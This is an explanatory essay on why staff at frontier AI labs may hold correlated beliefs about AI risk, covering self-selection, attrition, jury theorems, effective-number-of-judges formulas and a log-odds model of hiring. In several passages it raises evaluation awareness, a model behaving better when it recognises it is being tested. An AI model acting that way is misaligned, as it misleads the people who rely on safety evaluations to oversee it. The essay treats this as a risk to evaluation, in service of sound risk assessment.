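# Staff self-selection and shared worldview as sources of correlated belief in AI labs

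## What does it mean to say that a lab's staff hold correlated beliefs?

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, use the term for five of them: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The labs' employees build the models and also make many of the judgements about how dangerous the models are. Those judgements may not be independent. People who already hold similar views may choose the same employer, colleagues may persuade one another, and people who disagree may leave. A large, able staff could therefore agree about the risk and all be wrong in the same direction. They could also agree because they have seen the same good evidence, and it is hard to tell these cases apart.

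Staff write the risk assessments. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Two colleagues reviewed the work internally, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed it externally. Staff also decide which models the public gets. In August 2026, Anthropic was using an unreleased system heavily for coding and other internal work and had no plan to release it (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). When a model stays inside the company, hardly anyone except employees can judge it from use. Outside review is a partial check at best. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes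 settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on the company's internal report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

A finding about catastrophic risk can rest mainly on the opinions of a few employees. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 carried very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The model had already saturated most of the company's tests for that ability, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as below 50 percent. Five respondents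 at first gave some other answer. After Anthropic followed up with those five, fifteen of the sixteen respondents were recorded as "below 50 percent", and one had never answered the question directly. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it based that judgment on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence.

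### Agreement and correlated error

Fifteen matching answers look like fifteen pieces of evidence. Whether they are depends on how the answers came to match.

Suppose two teams of ten surveyors measure a river that is 50 metres wide. Within each team, the readings agree to within a few centimetres. The first team used tapes from ten different makers, and its readings centre on 50 metres. The second team cut all its tapes from a single roll that had stretched by 2 percent, so its readings centre on about 49 metres. Averaging reduces the small measuring errors in both teams, but it does not reduce the second team's one-metre error, and neither would adding ten more surveyors with tape from the same roll. Someone who saw only the readings would need to know where the tapes came from to tell which team to trust.

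The second team shows correlated error, which is the tendency of several judges to be wrong in the same direction on the same question, so that averaging their views does not cancel the mistake. Statisticians express the resulting loss of accuracy as an effective number of judges, the number of fully independent judges whose average would be as accurate as the group's. For the team with the stretched tape, this number is close to one, however many people join.

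METR objected to the staff survey partly because of its wording. The survey opened by telling respondents that it was a main input for deciding whether the model had reached a higher danger level. The table with the crucial question had a label about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought it plausible that this wording led people to give lower estimates. All sixteen respondents read the same wording, so any bias it caused would have been in the same direction. METR also recommended a larger sample, which would help average out individual differences but would not remove this shared bias.

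Someone can eventually remeasure a river with a better tape, but nobody can yet check a forecast of catastrophe from advanced AI against the outcome. How people came to believe the forecast therefore matters a good deal.

### Four routes to agreement

There is some evidence that researchers' views cluster by employer. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Those at frontier labs mostly saw a clear path, through incremental improvement, to AI that automates AI research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would need a conceptual breakthrough. The lab view is close to the scaling hypothesis, which holds that applying more computing power, data and model size to broadly known methods will keep producing more general abilities. Participants also reported that their colleagues tended to think as they did. A difference in expert judgement that goes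 with the type of employer is an affiliation effect. This one comes from a small, non-random sample. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only seven of the 25 who accepted worked at a frontier lab at the time. Finding an affiliation effect also does not establish its cause, and it could arise in four ways.

Self-selection occurs when people's prior beliefs affect whether they apply to an organisation and accept its offer. Lab researchers in the same interviews said that "deep believers" often leave academia for the labs.

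Socialisation is the change in a member's beliefs that colleagues, leaders and daily work cause after the member joins. *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), Slashdot's excerpt of a Washington Post piece, describes how the chief executive, Dario Amodei, leads through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks to all staff. Beliefs could spread this way, but the practice alone doesn't show how far they do.

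Attrition narrows the range of belief in a lab when staff who disagree with the prevailing view leave more often than others. An OpenAI employee, commenting on the essay *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, guessed that people there who care a lot about extinction risk often become very stressed and leave largely because of it.

Shared evidence is information that all staff have seen, such as results from unreleased models, and it can produce agreement without any bias. Outsiders don't see some of this evidence. Evaluators examined internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Outsiders who disagree with Anthropic's staff may therefore do so because they know less. A former lab researcher in the 2025 interviews said that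 people inside labs have also seen at first hand one argument for an imminent slowdown after another turn out false.

Of the routes to correlated belief, shared evidence threatens accuracy least, since good data ought to lead honest people to the same conclusions. But it can still mislead everyone at once. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may be more common than the company believes. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, every employee who relies on the results will be too optimistic, whatever they believed before joining.

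The other three routes are more dangerous because they can produce agreement without any new information about the risk. The members of a chess club all like chess, but their agreement is not evidence of the game's merits. The shared belief may still be true. A lab may attract people who were already better forecasters, in which case selection improves the group's judgement, and a newcomer who changes their mind after checking a colleague's reasoning has learned something. But an outsider who sees only the agreement cannot tell whether it arose in one of these ways. Ambiguous evidence makes the problem worse because prior beliefs can determine how people interpret it, and METR noted that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

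One way to separate evidence from the other routes to correlated belief is to show the same material to people with a different employer. METR came close to doing this at Anthropic in autumn 2026. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), evaluators with extensive access to private data agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low. They also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The evidence therefore led people outside the company to the same main conclusion, but there was less agreement about the warning threshold. This is only one comparison, and METR's staff are not a random sample of outsiders.

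### Three beliefs that people run together

A claim that lab staff "think it will be fine" could refer to any of three beliefs.

A person may believe that the risk from AI is small, or that it is manageable. The usual measure of the first belief is P(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, though definitions vary between surveys. The second is the belief that developers can keep the dangers of advanced AI acceptably low while development continues. Someone can hold it and still think the dangers are enormous, just as an engineer at a chemical plant may think the chemicals are very dangerous but trust the safety equipment. Anthropic's August report uses both kinds of argument. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which bears on how much danger there is, and that safeguards would probably stop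 certain harms from misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend).

The belief that one's own lab makes the outcome better is different again, because it compares the outcome with the lab to the outcome without it. Suppose an employee puts the chance of catastrophe at 30 percent if the lab exists and 33 percent if it doesn't. That employee thinks the risk is appalling but still has a coherent reason to work there.

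In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith explains why he decided to leave a grant-making organisation and help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. He thinks there is a double-digit probability that AI will destroy humanity's entire future, and a serious chance that Anthropic will play an important part in that. He also thinks that no company or other actor has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow anyone to try. Yet he judges Anthropic net positive in expectation, because a frontier company can do useful things that others cannot, such as sharing evidence of danger credibly or setting norms for the industry, and because he feels worse about the present landscape when he imagines it without Anthropic. He is less sure of this judgment than he would like to be, but it does not settle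 for him whether to work there, since a person can do good work inside an organisation that does harm overall.

Amodei gave the company's version of the argument in an October 2026 reply, which Mowshowitz (2026) reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He described the strategy as a "race to the top", in which a company raises standards across the industry by showing that responsible development is possible, and said that this works far better from the frontier. Critics accept that the reasoning is coherent but object to what it permits. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res (2026) argues that anyone who sets out to build superintelligence because others would do it worse also has a duty to do everything possible to change those circumstances.

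For the study of correlated error, the belief that one's own lab helps may matter more than P(doom). A lab's staff could put the probability of catastrophe anywhere from 1 to 50 percent, and so look diverse in a survey, while nearly all of them believe the world is better off with the lab in it. People who reject that belief have less reason to apply. A commenter under *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* found it worrying that so many people at so many different AI companies think their own employer would use power better than whichever company replaced it. It is hard to see how all of them could be right, though some may be.

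### Why nobody need be acting in bad faith

In the essay's toy case, a plan carries a true 10 percent chance of extinction, and people's estimates of that chance scatter at random. A company hires only people whose estimates are low enough for them to find the plan acceptable. Every employee then sincerely but mistakenly believes that the plan is a good one. Nobody has lied or rationalized, since each person holds the same honest estimate as before the interview. Recruiters don't have to ask about the estimates, because candidates with high ones may never apply. The essay uses its mechanisms to show that this kind of shared error is possible, and does not claim that they dominate in real companies. The error in the toy case does not depend on pay, though money can add a bias of its own, and Carlsmith lists salary and equity among the things that might distort his views.

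Correlated belief also differs from groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for a cohesive group's drift towards agreement at the expense of testing its assumptions. Groupthink develops through interaction, whereas selection can produce the same uniformity among people who have never met. Carlsmith had heard concerns about groupthink at Anthropic and said he could not assess them from outside. But a lab could be free of groupthink and still have correlated beliefs. Lab researchers told Field and colleagues that their labs' leaders openly raise worries about self-improving AI and encourage staff to discuss them. Such debate is a good defence against groupthink, but it cannot supply an objection that none of the staff hold.

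Correlation also doesn't require unanimity, since people can disagree about a great deal and still lean the same way on one question. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company of true believers, effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and staff with hopes for the stock-market listing.

Two claims therefore need separate tests. One is that people who join frontier labs already think the risk is manageable. If so, new recruits should differ on their first day from equally qualified people who went elsewhere. Carlsmith's case shows that there are exceptions, though he also believes he is substantially more worried about misalignment than the typical Anthropic employee. The other claim is that working at a lab then narrows the range of staff views. To test this, researchers would have to follow the same people over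 time, including those who quit. Comparing new staff with veterans would not be enough, because if the doubters leave, the remaining veterans will look more alike even if none of them has changed their mind. If shared evidence is the real cause of the correlation, outsiders who see the same evidence should come to share the staff's view.

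## How much do many experts know if their errors are correlated?

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, gave the classic argument for trusting the judgement of large groups. His jury theorem concerns a majority vote between two answers, one of which is correct. It assumes that every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to choose the correct answer, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) likens the votes to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth.

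If voters' errors are independent, a large group's majority can be almost always right even when each voter is only slightly better than chance. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, calculate that if 100,000 voters are each right 51 percent of the time, their majority will be right with a probability of about 0.99999999987. By the same reasoning, if a lab's 1,000 employees were each right 55 percent of the time and voted on yes-or-no questions about risk, the majority would be wrong less than once in a thousand votes. Dietrich and Spiekermann consider such near-infallibility absurd and attribute it to the premise of independence.

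Experts' errors can be correlated even if the experts never communicate. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks its economic advisers at the end of 2007 whether a recession is imminent, and prevents them from talking to one another. The advisers may still all be wrong because they have read the same misleading figures about the health of banks or interpreted the figures with the same faulty theory. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Independent Opinions?* (2013) distinguishes causal independence, where opinions do not affect one another, from probabilistic independence, where one opinion gives no information about another. Condorcet's argument requires probabilistic independence, which is lost when opinions have common causes. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) offers a simple test. Suppose you know that a defendant is guilty,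 and ten jurors have just voted "not guilty". You would infer that the evidence was misleading and expect the eleventh juror to be wrong too. If Condorcet's premise held, you could infer nothing about the eleventh vote from the first ten mistakes.

### The effective number of judges

Many questions about AI risk have numerical answers, and for these a formula gives exactly how much correlated errors reduce accuracy. Suppose n judges estimate the same quantity, and each estimate equals the truth plus an error. The errors average zero over many questions, each has variance σ² (its average squared size), and the errors of any two judges have correlation r. If r is 0, one judge's error carries no information about another's, while if r is 1, all the judges make the same error.

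The variance of the sum of the errors has n variance terms, each equal to σ², and n(n − 1) covariance terms, each equal to rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

variance of the average = σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If m judges were fully independent, the variance of their average would be σ²/m. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for m gives the effective number of judges:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

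As n grows, m approaches 1/r but never exceeds it, because each judge's error has a shared part with variance rσ² and a private part with variance (1 − r)σ². Averaging shrinks the private part but doesn't reduce the shared part, just as it didn't reduce the error from the stretched measuring tape.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed more generally that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as some smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly. The table gives the effective number of judges for several group sizes and correlations.

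| Number of judges | r = 0.01 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| 16 | 13.9 | 9.1 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 16.8 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 91.0 | 19.6 | 3.3 |
| Ceiling (1/r) | 100 | 20 | 3.3 |

A staff of 1,000 whose errors correlate at r = 0.3 counts as about 3.3 independent judges, and sixteen of them would supply most of that. Five independent outsiders with the same individual skill would produce a more accurate average than the whole staff. At r = 0.05, the same staff counts as about 20 independent judges, and its average would be more accurate than that of the five outsiders. Both correlations sound modest, and people inside an organisation would find it hard to guess which one applied.

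The outsiders' advantage at r = 0.3 is also fragile. It disappears if their individual error variance is more than about 1.5 times that of the staff, which means a typical error only 23 percent larger. Outsiders who have never worked with a frontier model could easily be that much worse. The advantage also disappears if the correlation among the outsiders' errors is above roughly 0.13, as it might well be among people who read the same papers and attend the same conferences.

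The relative importance of skill and independence depends on the size of the group. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* (Lamberson and Page, 2012) models forecasters of several types, with errors more closely correlated within a type than between types. The most accurate type should be in the majority in a small group, but in a large group the type whose members' errors are least correlated with one another should dominate, even if its members are individually less accurate.

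Giving everyone equal weight makes poor use of the outsiders. Suppose their errors are uncorrelated with the staff's. A plain average of all 1,005 estimates is then only as accurate as the average of about 3.4 independent judges, because the five outsiders barely move it. Averaging each group separately, then giving the staff's figure a weight of 40 percent and the outsiders' figure 60 percent, raises the equivalent number of judges to about 8.3.

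The effective number leaves out one kind of error altogether. Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, writes the expected squared error of an average as

bias² + variance/n + covariance × (n − 1)/n

The bias is the amount by which the judges are wrong on average over many questions, and adding more judges does not reduce it. If a lab's hiring lowered every employee's estimate of the risk by the same amount, r could be zero and the staff's average would still be too low.

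### What disagreement is worth

Page's diversity prediction theorem applies to a single set of estimates, with no assumptions about probability. The squared error of the group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus their diversity, which is the variance of their estimates around the group's average.

The theorem is easy to check on a quantity that someone can later measure. Suppose three engineers estimate a component's failure rate at 2, 4 and 6 percent, and tests then show that the rate is 12 percent. The engineers missed by 10, 8 and 6 points, so their average squared error is (100 + 64 + 36)/3, or 66.7. Their average estimate is 4, and their diversity is (4 + 0 + 4)/3, or 2.7. Subtracting the diversity from the average squared error gives 64, the square of the average estimate's 8-point error. The engineers disagreed, but all of their estimates were too low, and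 their disagreement removed only 4 percent of the squared error.

If an engineer who says 22 replaces the one who said 6, the most accurate of the three, the members become less accurate on average. The newcomer misses by ten points, as much as the engineer who said 2. But the group's estimate rises from 4 to 9.3 percent, and its squared error falls from 64 to about 7, because the newcomer's overestimate partly offsets the others' underestimates.

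Wider disagreement does not by itself make the average more accurate. Estimates of 0, 4 and 8 percent have four times the diversity of the original three, but their average is still 4 and the squared error is still 64, because the members' average error has risen by exactly as much as their diversity. Romaniega's *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) makes this point against a lecture in which Page blamed the madness of crowds on like-minded people who are all wrong. A large collective error implies only that the members' average error is much larger than their diversity, which need not be small. Romaniega also quotes a book in which Page gets this right and warns against simply choosing the most diverse group.

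Diversity is the only term in the theorem that we can calculate before anyone knows the answer. A wide spread of P(doom) among lab staff would therefore be only weakly reassuring, because the estimates could still all be too high or all be too low.

### Juries that share their evidence

Jury theorists have spent decades revising Condorcet's premises, including the assumption that jurors vote independently. In the 1990s Krishna Ladha showed that shared information and other common causes typically make votes correlated even when jurors don't influence one another. Ladha and others also proved theorems in which majorities decide better when votes are more independent. But much of this early work kept Condorcet's conclusion that very large juries are almost certain to be right. According to Dietrich and List, juries in these models still approached certainty as they grew, only more slowly, as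 long as their votes were not too highly correlated.

Dietrich and List reached a different limit with a model in which the truth affects the evidence and jurors see only the evidence. Each juror is more likely than not to interpret it as an ideal observer would. As the jury grows, its chance of being right approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, because extra jurors correct only mistakes in reading the evidence. The same limit applies to a lab whose staff all rely on safety tests that an AI model may recognise as tests, which could make the results misleading.

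Dietrich and Spiekermann extended the idea to every common cause, including shared theories. They call a problem difficult if the circumstances make each expert more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose half of all problems are easy and half are difficult, and each adviser gets 99 percent of the easy ones and 49 percent of the difficult ones right. One adviser is then right on 74 percent of problems. The majority of a very large panel is right on only 50 percent, because it gets every easy problem right and every difficult one wrong. With 1,001 advisers, the majority is right on about 63 percent, so the government would do better to ask one of them at random.

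Larger groups are more accurate if experts face problems on which they are right 60 percent of the time at least as often as problems on which they are right 40 percent of the time, and if the same holds for every other pair of rates equally far above and below 50 percent. Even then, the group's accuracy has a ceiling. If 80 percent of problems are easy (each expert is more likely to be right than wrong) and the rest are difficult (each is more likely to be wrong), accuracy approaches 80 percent as the group grows.

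The condition is stricter than it may look. Suppose advisers are right 99 percent of the time on four problems out of five and 40 percent of the time on the fifth. Overall, one adviser is right 87 percent of the time, but a huge panel is right only 80 percent of the time. Mirta Galesic and colleagues modelled expert panels that face mostly easy tasks and a few difficult ones, and found that small panels were more accurate than large ones, the Santa Fe Institute reported. Albert Kao and Iain Couzin modelled animal groups whose members follow a mixture of correlated and uncorrelated cues, and found that groups of 5 to 20 chose better than an infinitely large crowd, according to National Geographic.

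We don't know whether catastrophe from advanced AI is a difficult problem in this sense. Dietrich and Spiekermann's example of one is the recession of 2009, which very few economists saw coming even though they had earlier recessions to learn from. People forecasting an AI catastrophe have no earlier case to study.

### Does diversity trump ability?

In 2004, Lu Hong and Scott Page made the much bolder claim that "diversity trumps ability". Their theorem is about searching for the best of a finite set of options. A problem solver is a rule that takes any option and returns one at least as good, and that makes no further progress when applied to its own answer. Hong and Page assume that every solver sometimes stops short of the best option, that for every other option some solver will move to a different one, and that one solver is best on average. Solvers are drawn at random, with repeats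 allowed. With probability one, there are group sizes at which a randomly drawn group outperforms a group of the same size made up of the best individual solvers from a larger draw.

An example from Romaniega shows the mechanism. Four options, A to D, are worth 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. Solver 1 moves from A to B and from C to D, but gets stuck at B. Solver 2 moves from B to C, but gets stuck at A and at C. Averaged over the four starting points, solver 1 does better, 0.75 against 0.69. Yet any number of copies of solver 1 will get stuck at B if they start at A or B, whereas the two solvers together always reach D.

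*Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, a 2014 paper by the mathematician Abigail Thompson, gives a counterexample to the theorem as Hong and Page stated it. The counterexample relies on two options having equal value, so forbidding ties repairs the proof, but Thompson considers the repaired theorem trivial. Its assumptions already guarantee that all the solvers together always succeed and that the best one alone sometimes fails, and the group of "best" solvers in the proof consists of copies of that one solver. With a pool of six solvers, for instance, fifty random picks will almost certainly include all six, while the best fifty out of 10,000 picks will almost certainly all be copies of the top performer. Thompson concludes that the theorem has no bearing on hiring, because employers do not hire copies of one person.

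Hong and Page had also run a simulation in which ten solvers chosen at random from 6,840 beat the ten best. Thompson reproduced this result, but when she assembled groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, they did worse than the median random group. She attributed the original result to randomness. Later replies focused on the simulation. Daniel Singer argued in 2019 that diversity does explain its result. In lecture slides, Page (2021) attached conditions to the claim, including that the solvers have different methods and that the problem is hard. Romaniega sided with Thompson and proved a theorem with the opposite conclusion. The theorem assumes that members can undo each other's proposals and that the diverse group contains one member who makes a single kind of mistake. The able group then always finds the best option, while the diverse group sometimes doesn't.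 These assumptions are as convenient as Hong and Page's, which supports the complaint that the result depends on which assumptions are chosen.

For judgements about AI risk, a more important assumption in Hong and Page's model is that everyone recognises a better option as soon as somebody proposes it. This is reasonable for fixing a software bug, where the program either runs or doesn't, but poor for forecasting a catastrophe, because colleagues may not recognise a correct objection when they hear it. The variance formula is enough to justify worrying about correlated error without the Hong-Page theorem.

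### The missing number

Nobody has measured r at a frontier lab, so the values of 0.3 and 0.05 are only illustrations. Measuring it would require many forecasts by the same people on questions with known answers. Agreement among staff can't be used to estimate r, because the spread of opinions within a group reflects only the part of each member's error that the others don't share. A lab could score its employees' predictions on questions such as the next model's test results, but the correlation between their errors might be very different on questions about catastrophe.

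A group with a high r can still be accurate. The effective number compares a group with one of its own members, and shared evidence can make every member more accurate while making their errors more alike. Suppose outsiders estimate some risk with independent errors whose variance is 100. Lab staff have seen an internal experiment that reduces their individual error variance to 20, with 15 from noise in the experiment and 5 from each person's own reading of it. The staff's r is then 0.75, and 1,000 of them count as only 1.3 independent judges. But the average of their estimates has an error variance of about 15, compared with 20 for the average of five outsiders, so the staff's average is more accurate. If the noise in the experiment had a variance of 25 rather than 15, the five outsiders' average would be more accurate, even though the staff's answers would be just as close together as before.

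## How can self-selection shift what an organisation believes?

An organisation's average belief can shift without any member changing their mind, if people who hold one view are more likely to join or to stay. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider built a general theory of organisations on this kind of sorting in "The People Make the Place" (1987). At the time, most researchers explained behaviour at work by the situation people were in. Schneider (1982), in *Interactional Psychology and Organizational Behavior*, had already objected that much of their evidence came from laboratory experiments, where the experimenter assigns people to situations at random. In working life, people choose their situations and leave the ones that don't suit them.

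In Schneider's attraction-selection-attrition model, a founder starts an organisation with certain goals, which influence how it works and how it looks from outside. Job seekers apply where they expect to fit, based on what they can see of the organisation (attraction). The organisation hires applicants who have the attributes it wants (selection), and some new members leave when they find they don't fit (attrition). Those who remain shape what the next job seekers see and do the next round of hiring, so each cycle narrows the range of people a little further. Schneider (2020), in *People Management in Work Organizations*, gives the example that accounting firms differ from advertising agencies because different kinds of people go into them.

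Unlike socialisation, the model does not require the job to change anyone. Schneider expected the result to be harmful. Billsberry (2004) explains in *ASA Theory* that Schneider predicted organisations would become ingrown and resistant to change.

### Do organisations become homogeneous?

The best-known test, by Schneider, Smith and colleagues (1998) in *Personality and organizations*, analysed the personality scores of about 13,000 managers from 142 American organisations. The managers, mostly middle-aged white men, had taken the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator during a leadership course. This questionnaire scores people on four scales, such as extraversion against introversion. *Testing the Homogeneity Hypothesis of Personality*, a later review of the evidence, reports that the organisation a manager worked for accounted for 24 percent of the variance in scores, or 16 percent after allowing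 for industry.

The same paper reports a European test that found much less similarity. In it, 2,745 managers from 165 organisations in 30 countries took the same questionnaire. On each scale, the organisation accounted for between 0.3 and 4.1 percent of the variance, and differences between individuals accounted for more than 92 percent. On two of the four scales, managers in over a third of the organisations agreed significantly more than random answers would, but on the other two, this was true in only about a tenth. Some groups had only two managers, so the test could easily have missed real similarity, but leaving out the smallest groups barely changed the results.

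Part of the gap between 24 percent and 4 percent may come from the method. The American figure covers all four scales jointly, and four unrelated scales at about 7 percent each can produce a joint figure of 24 percent.

Differences between organisations also don't show that any organisation has become more uniform. In *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?*, Oh, Han and colleagues (2018) point out that the usual statistical test can seem to support Schneider's model whenever organisations differ enough on average, however varied each one is inside. Earlier researchers had measured people only once, so they could not observe change over time. Oh and colleagues measured personality repeatedly and found that organisations did become more uniform, to varying degrees. Selection did most to make members of the same organisation alike, while attraction did most to make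 organisations differ from one another.

Tests of the separate stages have had mixed results. Billsberry compared the values of 621 applicants to nine British utility companies with those of other people seeking similar work, the companies' employees and their senior managers. Applicants' values did resemble those of others in their line of work, but after controlling for this, Billsberry found no evidence that companies attracted people who shared their values. In *Do People Make the Place?*, people chose between job offers from two organisations. Those who preferred one differed from those who preferred the other in their need for achievement, but not in any other need the study measured.

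The evidence on attrition is also inconsistent. Billsberry describes a 1991 study of 939 executives in 93 top management teams at American banks, which found that executives who differed more from their teammates in age, education and similar characteristics were more likely to leave. But another 1991 study, of 344 managers in four British organisations, found support for attraction and selection but not for attrition. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* also reports no support for attrition.

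Occupation is a serious rival explanation for similarity within organisations. Satterwhite, Fleenor and colleagues, in *A case for homogeneity of personality at the occupational level*, studied 6,582 people in eight organisations and eight occupations, and found similar personalities within both. Schaubroeck, Ganster and Jones (1998), in *Organization and Occupation Influences in the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Process*, studied 681 people in five organisations and found that occupation had a larger effect than organisation. *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations* (Rossetti, Biemann and Dlouhy, 2025) provides the clearest evidence over time, and it also concerns occupations. It used a German panel that followed people's careers from 2005 to 2017. People with similar personalities joined similar occupations, and those who were unlike others in their occupation were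 more likely to leave it. Socialisation also played a part, since people who stayed in similar occupations grew more alike.

If people choose the type of work before they choose the company, as Billsberry's applicants seem to have done, rival AI labs will hire from people who have already self-selected in the same way. When two labs agree, the second opinion would then be less independent than outsiders might assume from the separate company names.

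Most of these researchers measured personality or values, and none measured beliefs about risk. Selection on belief could be stronger, because AI labs publish their views on the dangers of AI, whereas a job seeker can't easily find out how introverted a company's managers are. A person's view of those dangers also directly affects whether they find the work acceptable. Selection on belief could also be weaker, because someone who has never thought much about catastrophe may take the best job on offer.

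### Hiring people who sincerely underestimate the risk

In *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* (2025), Vojta Kovarik applies the idea of selection to beliefs about catastrophe. Kovarik observes that, in purely financial terms, the end of the world is no worse for a company than bankruptcy. A company that followed only its financial interests would accept a 10 percent chance of destroying the world rather than lose 20 percent of its market share for certain, even though virtually every employee might prefer to lose the market share. Kovarik gives several explanations of how a company could take this gamble without employing bad people. One is selective hiring, since staff who sincerely underestimate the danger will support the gamble.

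Such practices can arise without anyone planning them. Kovarik expects them to arise mostly through competition, since companies whose habits help the bottom line tend to do better. The filter could be hidden in a vague criterion such as "culture fit", or in a trait that happens to go with optimism about AI. A little evidence suggests that uniform groups can have an advantage. *Testing the Homogeneity Hypothesis of Personality* reviews a study of 47 military teams in which those whose members were more alike in agreeableness received higher performance ratings. But a team that works together smoothly can still misjudge a danger it has never faced.

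An OpenAI employee who commented on the essay thought that selective hiring was "very real" and that many people worried about extinction refuse to join. But the employee also said that growth pushed the other way, because OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year and groups of recruits from Google and Amazon had brought their old employers' cultures with them. The employee added that most people see their job as just a job.

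Kovarik also warns against making the idea impossible to refute. If a study found no sign of selection on belief, a critic could always reply that the selection must be more indirect.

### A model of selection on belief

A simple model shows how far selection could move a lab's average belief. It measures belief in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p, to spread out probabilities that bunch together near zero. A probability of 10 percent has log-odds of about −2.2.

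Suppose the log-odds that qualified candidates assign to catastrophe follow a normal distribution centred on 10 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.2. About two thirds of the candidates then put the probability between 3 and 27 percent. If only the less worried half joins, the average log-odds falls by

1.2 × √(2/π) = 0.96

to about −3.15, which corresponds to a probability of 4 percent. The standard deviation falls to

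1.2 × √(1 − 2/π) = 0.72

If only the more worried half joins, the average rises by the same 0.96, to a value that corresponds to 22 percent. The standard deviation again falls to 0.72.

In practice, pay, location and interest in the work also affect who joins. We can represent this by ranking candidates on their overall willingness to join, which correlates only weakly (0.3) with low worry. The table compares these cases and adds one in which a lab attracts people from both ends of the distribution.

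| Who joins | Probability at the average log-odds | Standard deviation of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 10% | 1.20 |
| The less worried half | 4% | 0.72 |
| The more worried half | 22% | 0.72 |
| The more willing half, if willingness correlates at 0.3 with low worry | 8% | 1.17 |
| The most willing twentieth, with the same correlation | 5% | 1.15 |
| The least worried quarter and the most worried quarter | 10% | 1.64 |

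When belief and willingness to join are only weakly correlated, selection moves the average belief much more than the spread. The shift in the average is proportional to the correlation, while the fall in variance is proportional to its square. If one candidate in twenty joins, a correlation of 0.3 is enough to halve the lab's typical estimate, yet the staff disagree almost as much as the candidates did. Selection could therefore have shifted a lab's average belief substantially even if its staff often disagree.

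This also changes how we should interpret the small effects in the personality research. If an organisation accounts for 4 percent of the variance in some trait, the typical organisation's average lies about 0.2 standard deviations from the general average. For the candidates in the model, that would move the typical estimate from 10 percent to about 8 or 12 percent. The shift is modest, but it would not average out in a larger staff.

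The model does not determine the direction of the shift. People who think the risk is low may find a lab's work more acceptable, as in Kovarik's argument. But people who think the risk is high have a stronger reason to work on reducing it, and they may expect to have the most influence at a lab. Both motives could be present in the same company, with worried people joining the safety teams and unworried people joining the product teams. That would leave the average near 10 percent and make the staff's views more varied than those of the pool they came from.

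The less worried half and the more worried half have the same spread, so measuring uniformity would not show the direction of the shift either. Finding the direction requires observation, ideally by asking candidates for their estimates before they apply and then recording who joins. Even then, a shift is an error only if the candidates' original average was about right. If the true probability were 4 percent, hiring the less worried half would make the lab's average more accurate.

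### Selection among founders

Lab founders are a selected group too. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed a general form of this problem, which they named the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several people share the same goals and any one of them could carry out a project alone. Each person privately estimates whether the project would do more good than harm. The project goes ahead if even one of them decides in favour, so the outcome depends on the most favourable estimate in the group.

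Suppose ten equally informed people estimate the value of founding an AI lab, and their errors are independent, normally distributed and zero on average. The most optimistic of the ten will overestimate the value by an average of 1.54 standard deviations. If the most optimistic person is the one who founds the lab, the founder's estimate will tend to be too high even though none of the ten has a biased way of thinking. This bias grows with the number of potential founders, and with a hundred it is about 2.5 standard deviations.

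If the lab would do harm equal to one standard deviation of these errors, each person has a 16 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it would do good. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is 82 percent.

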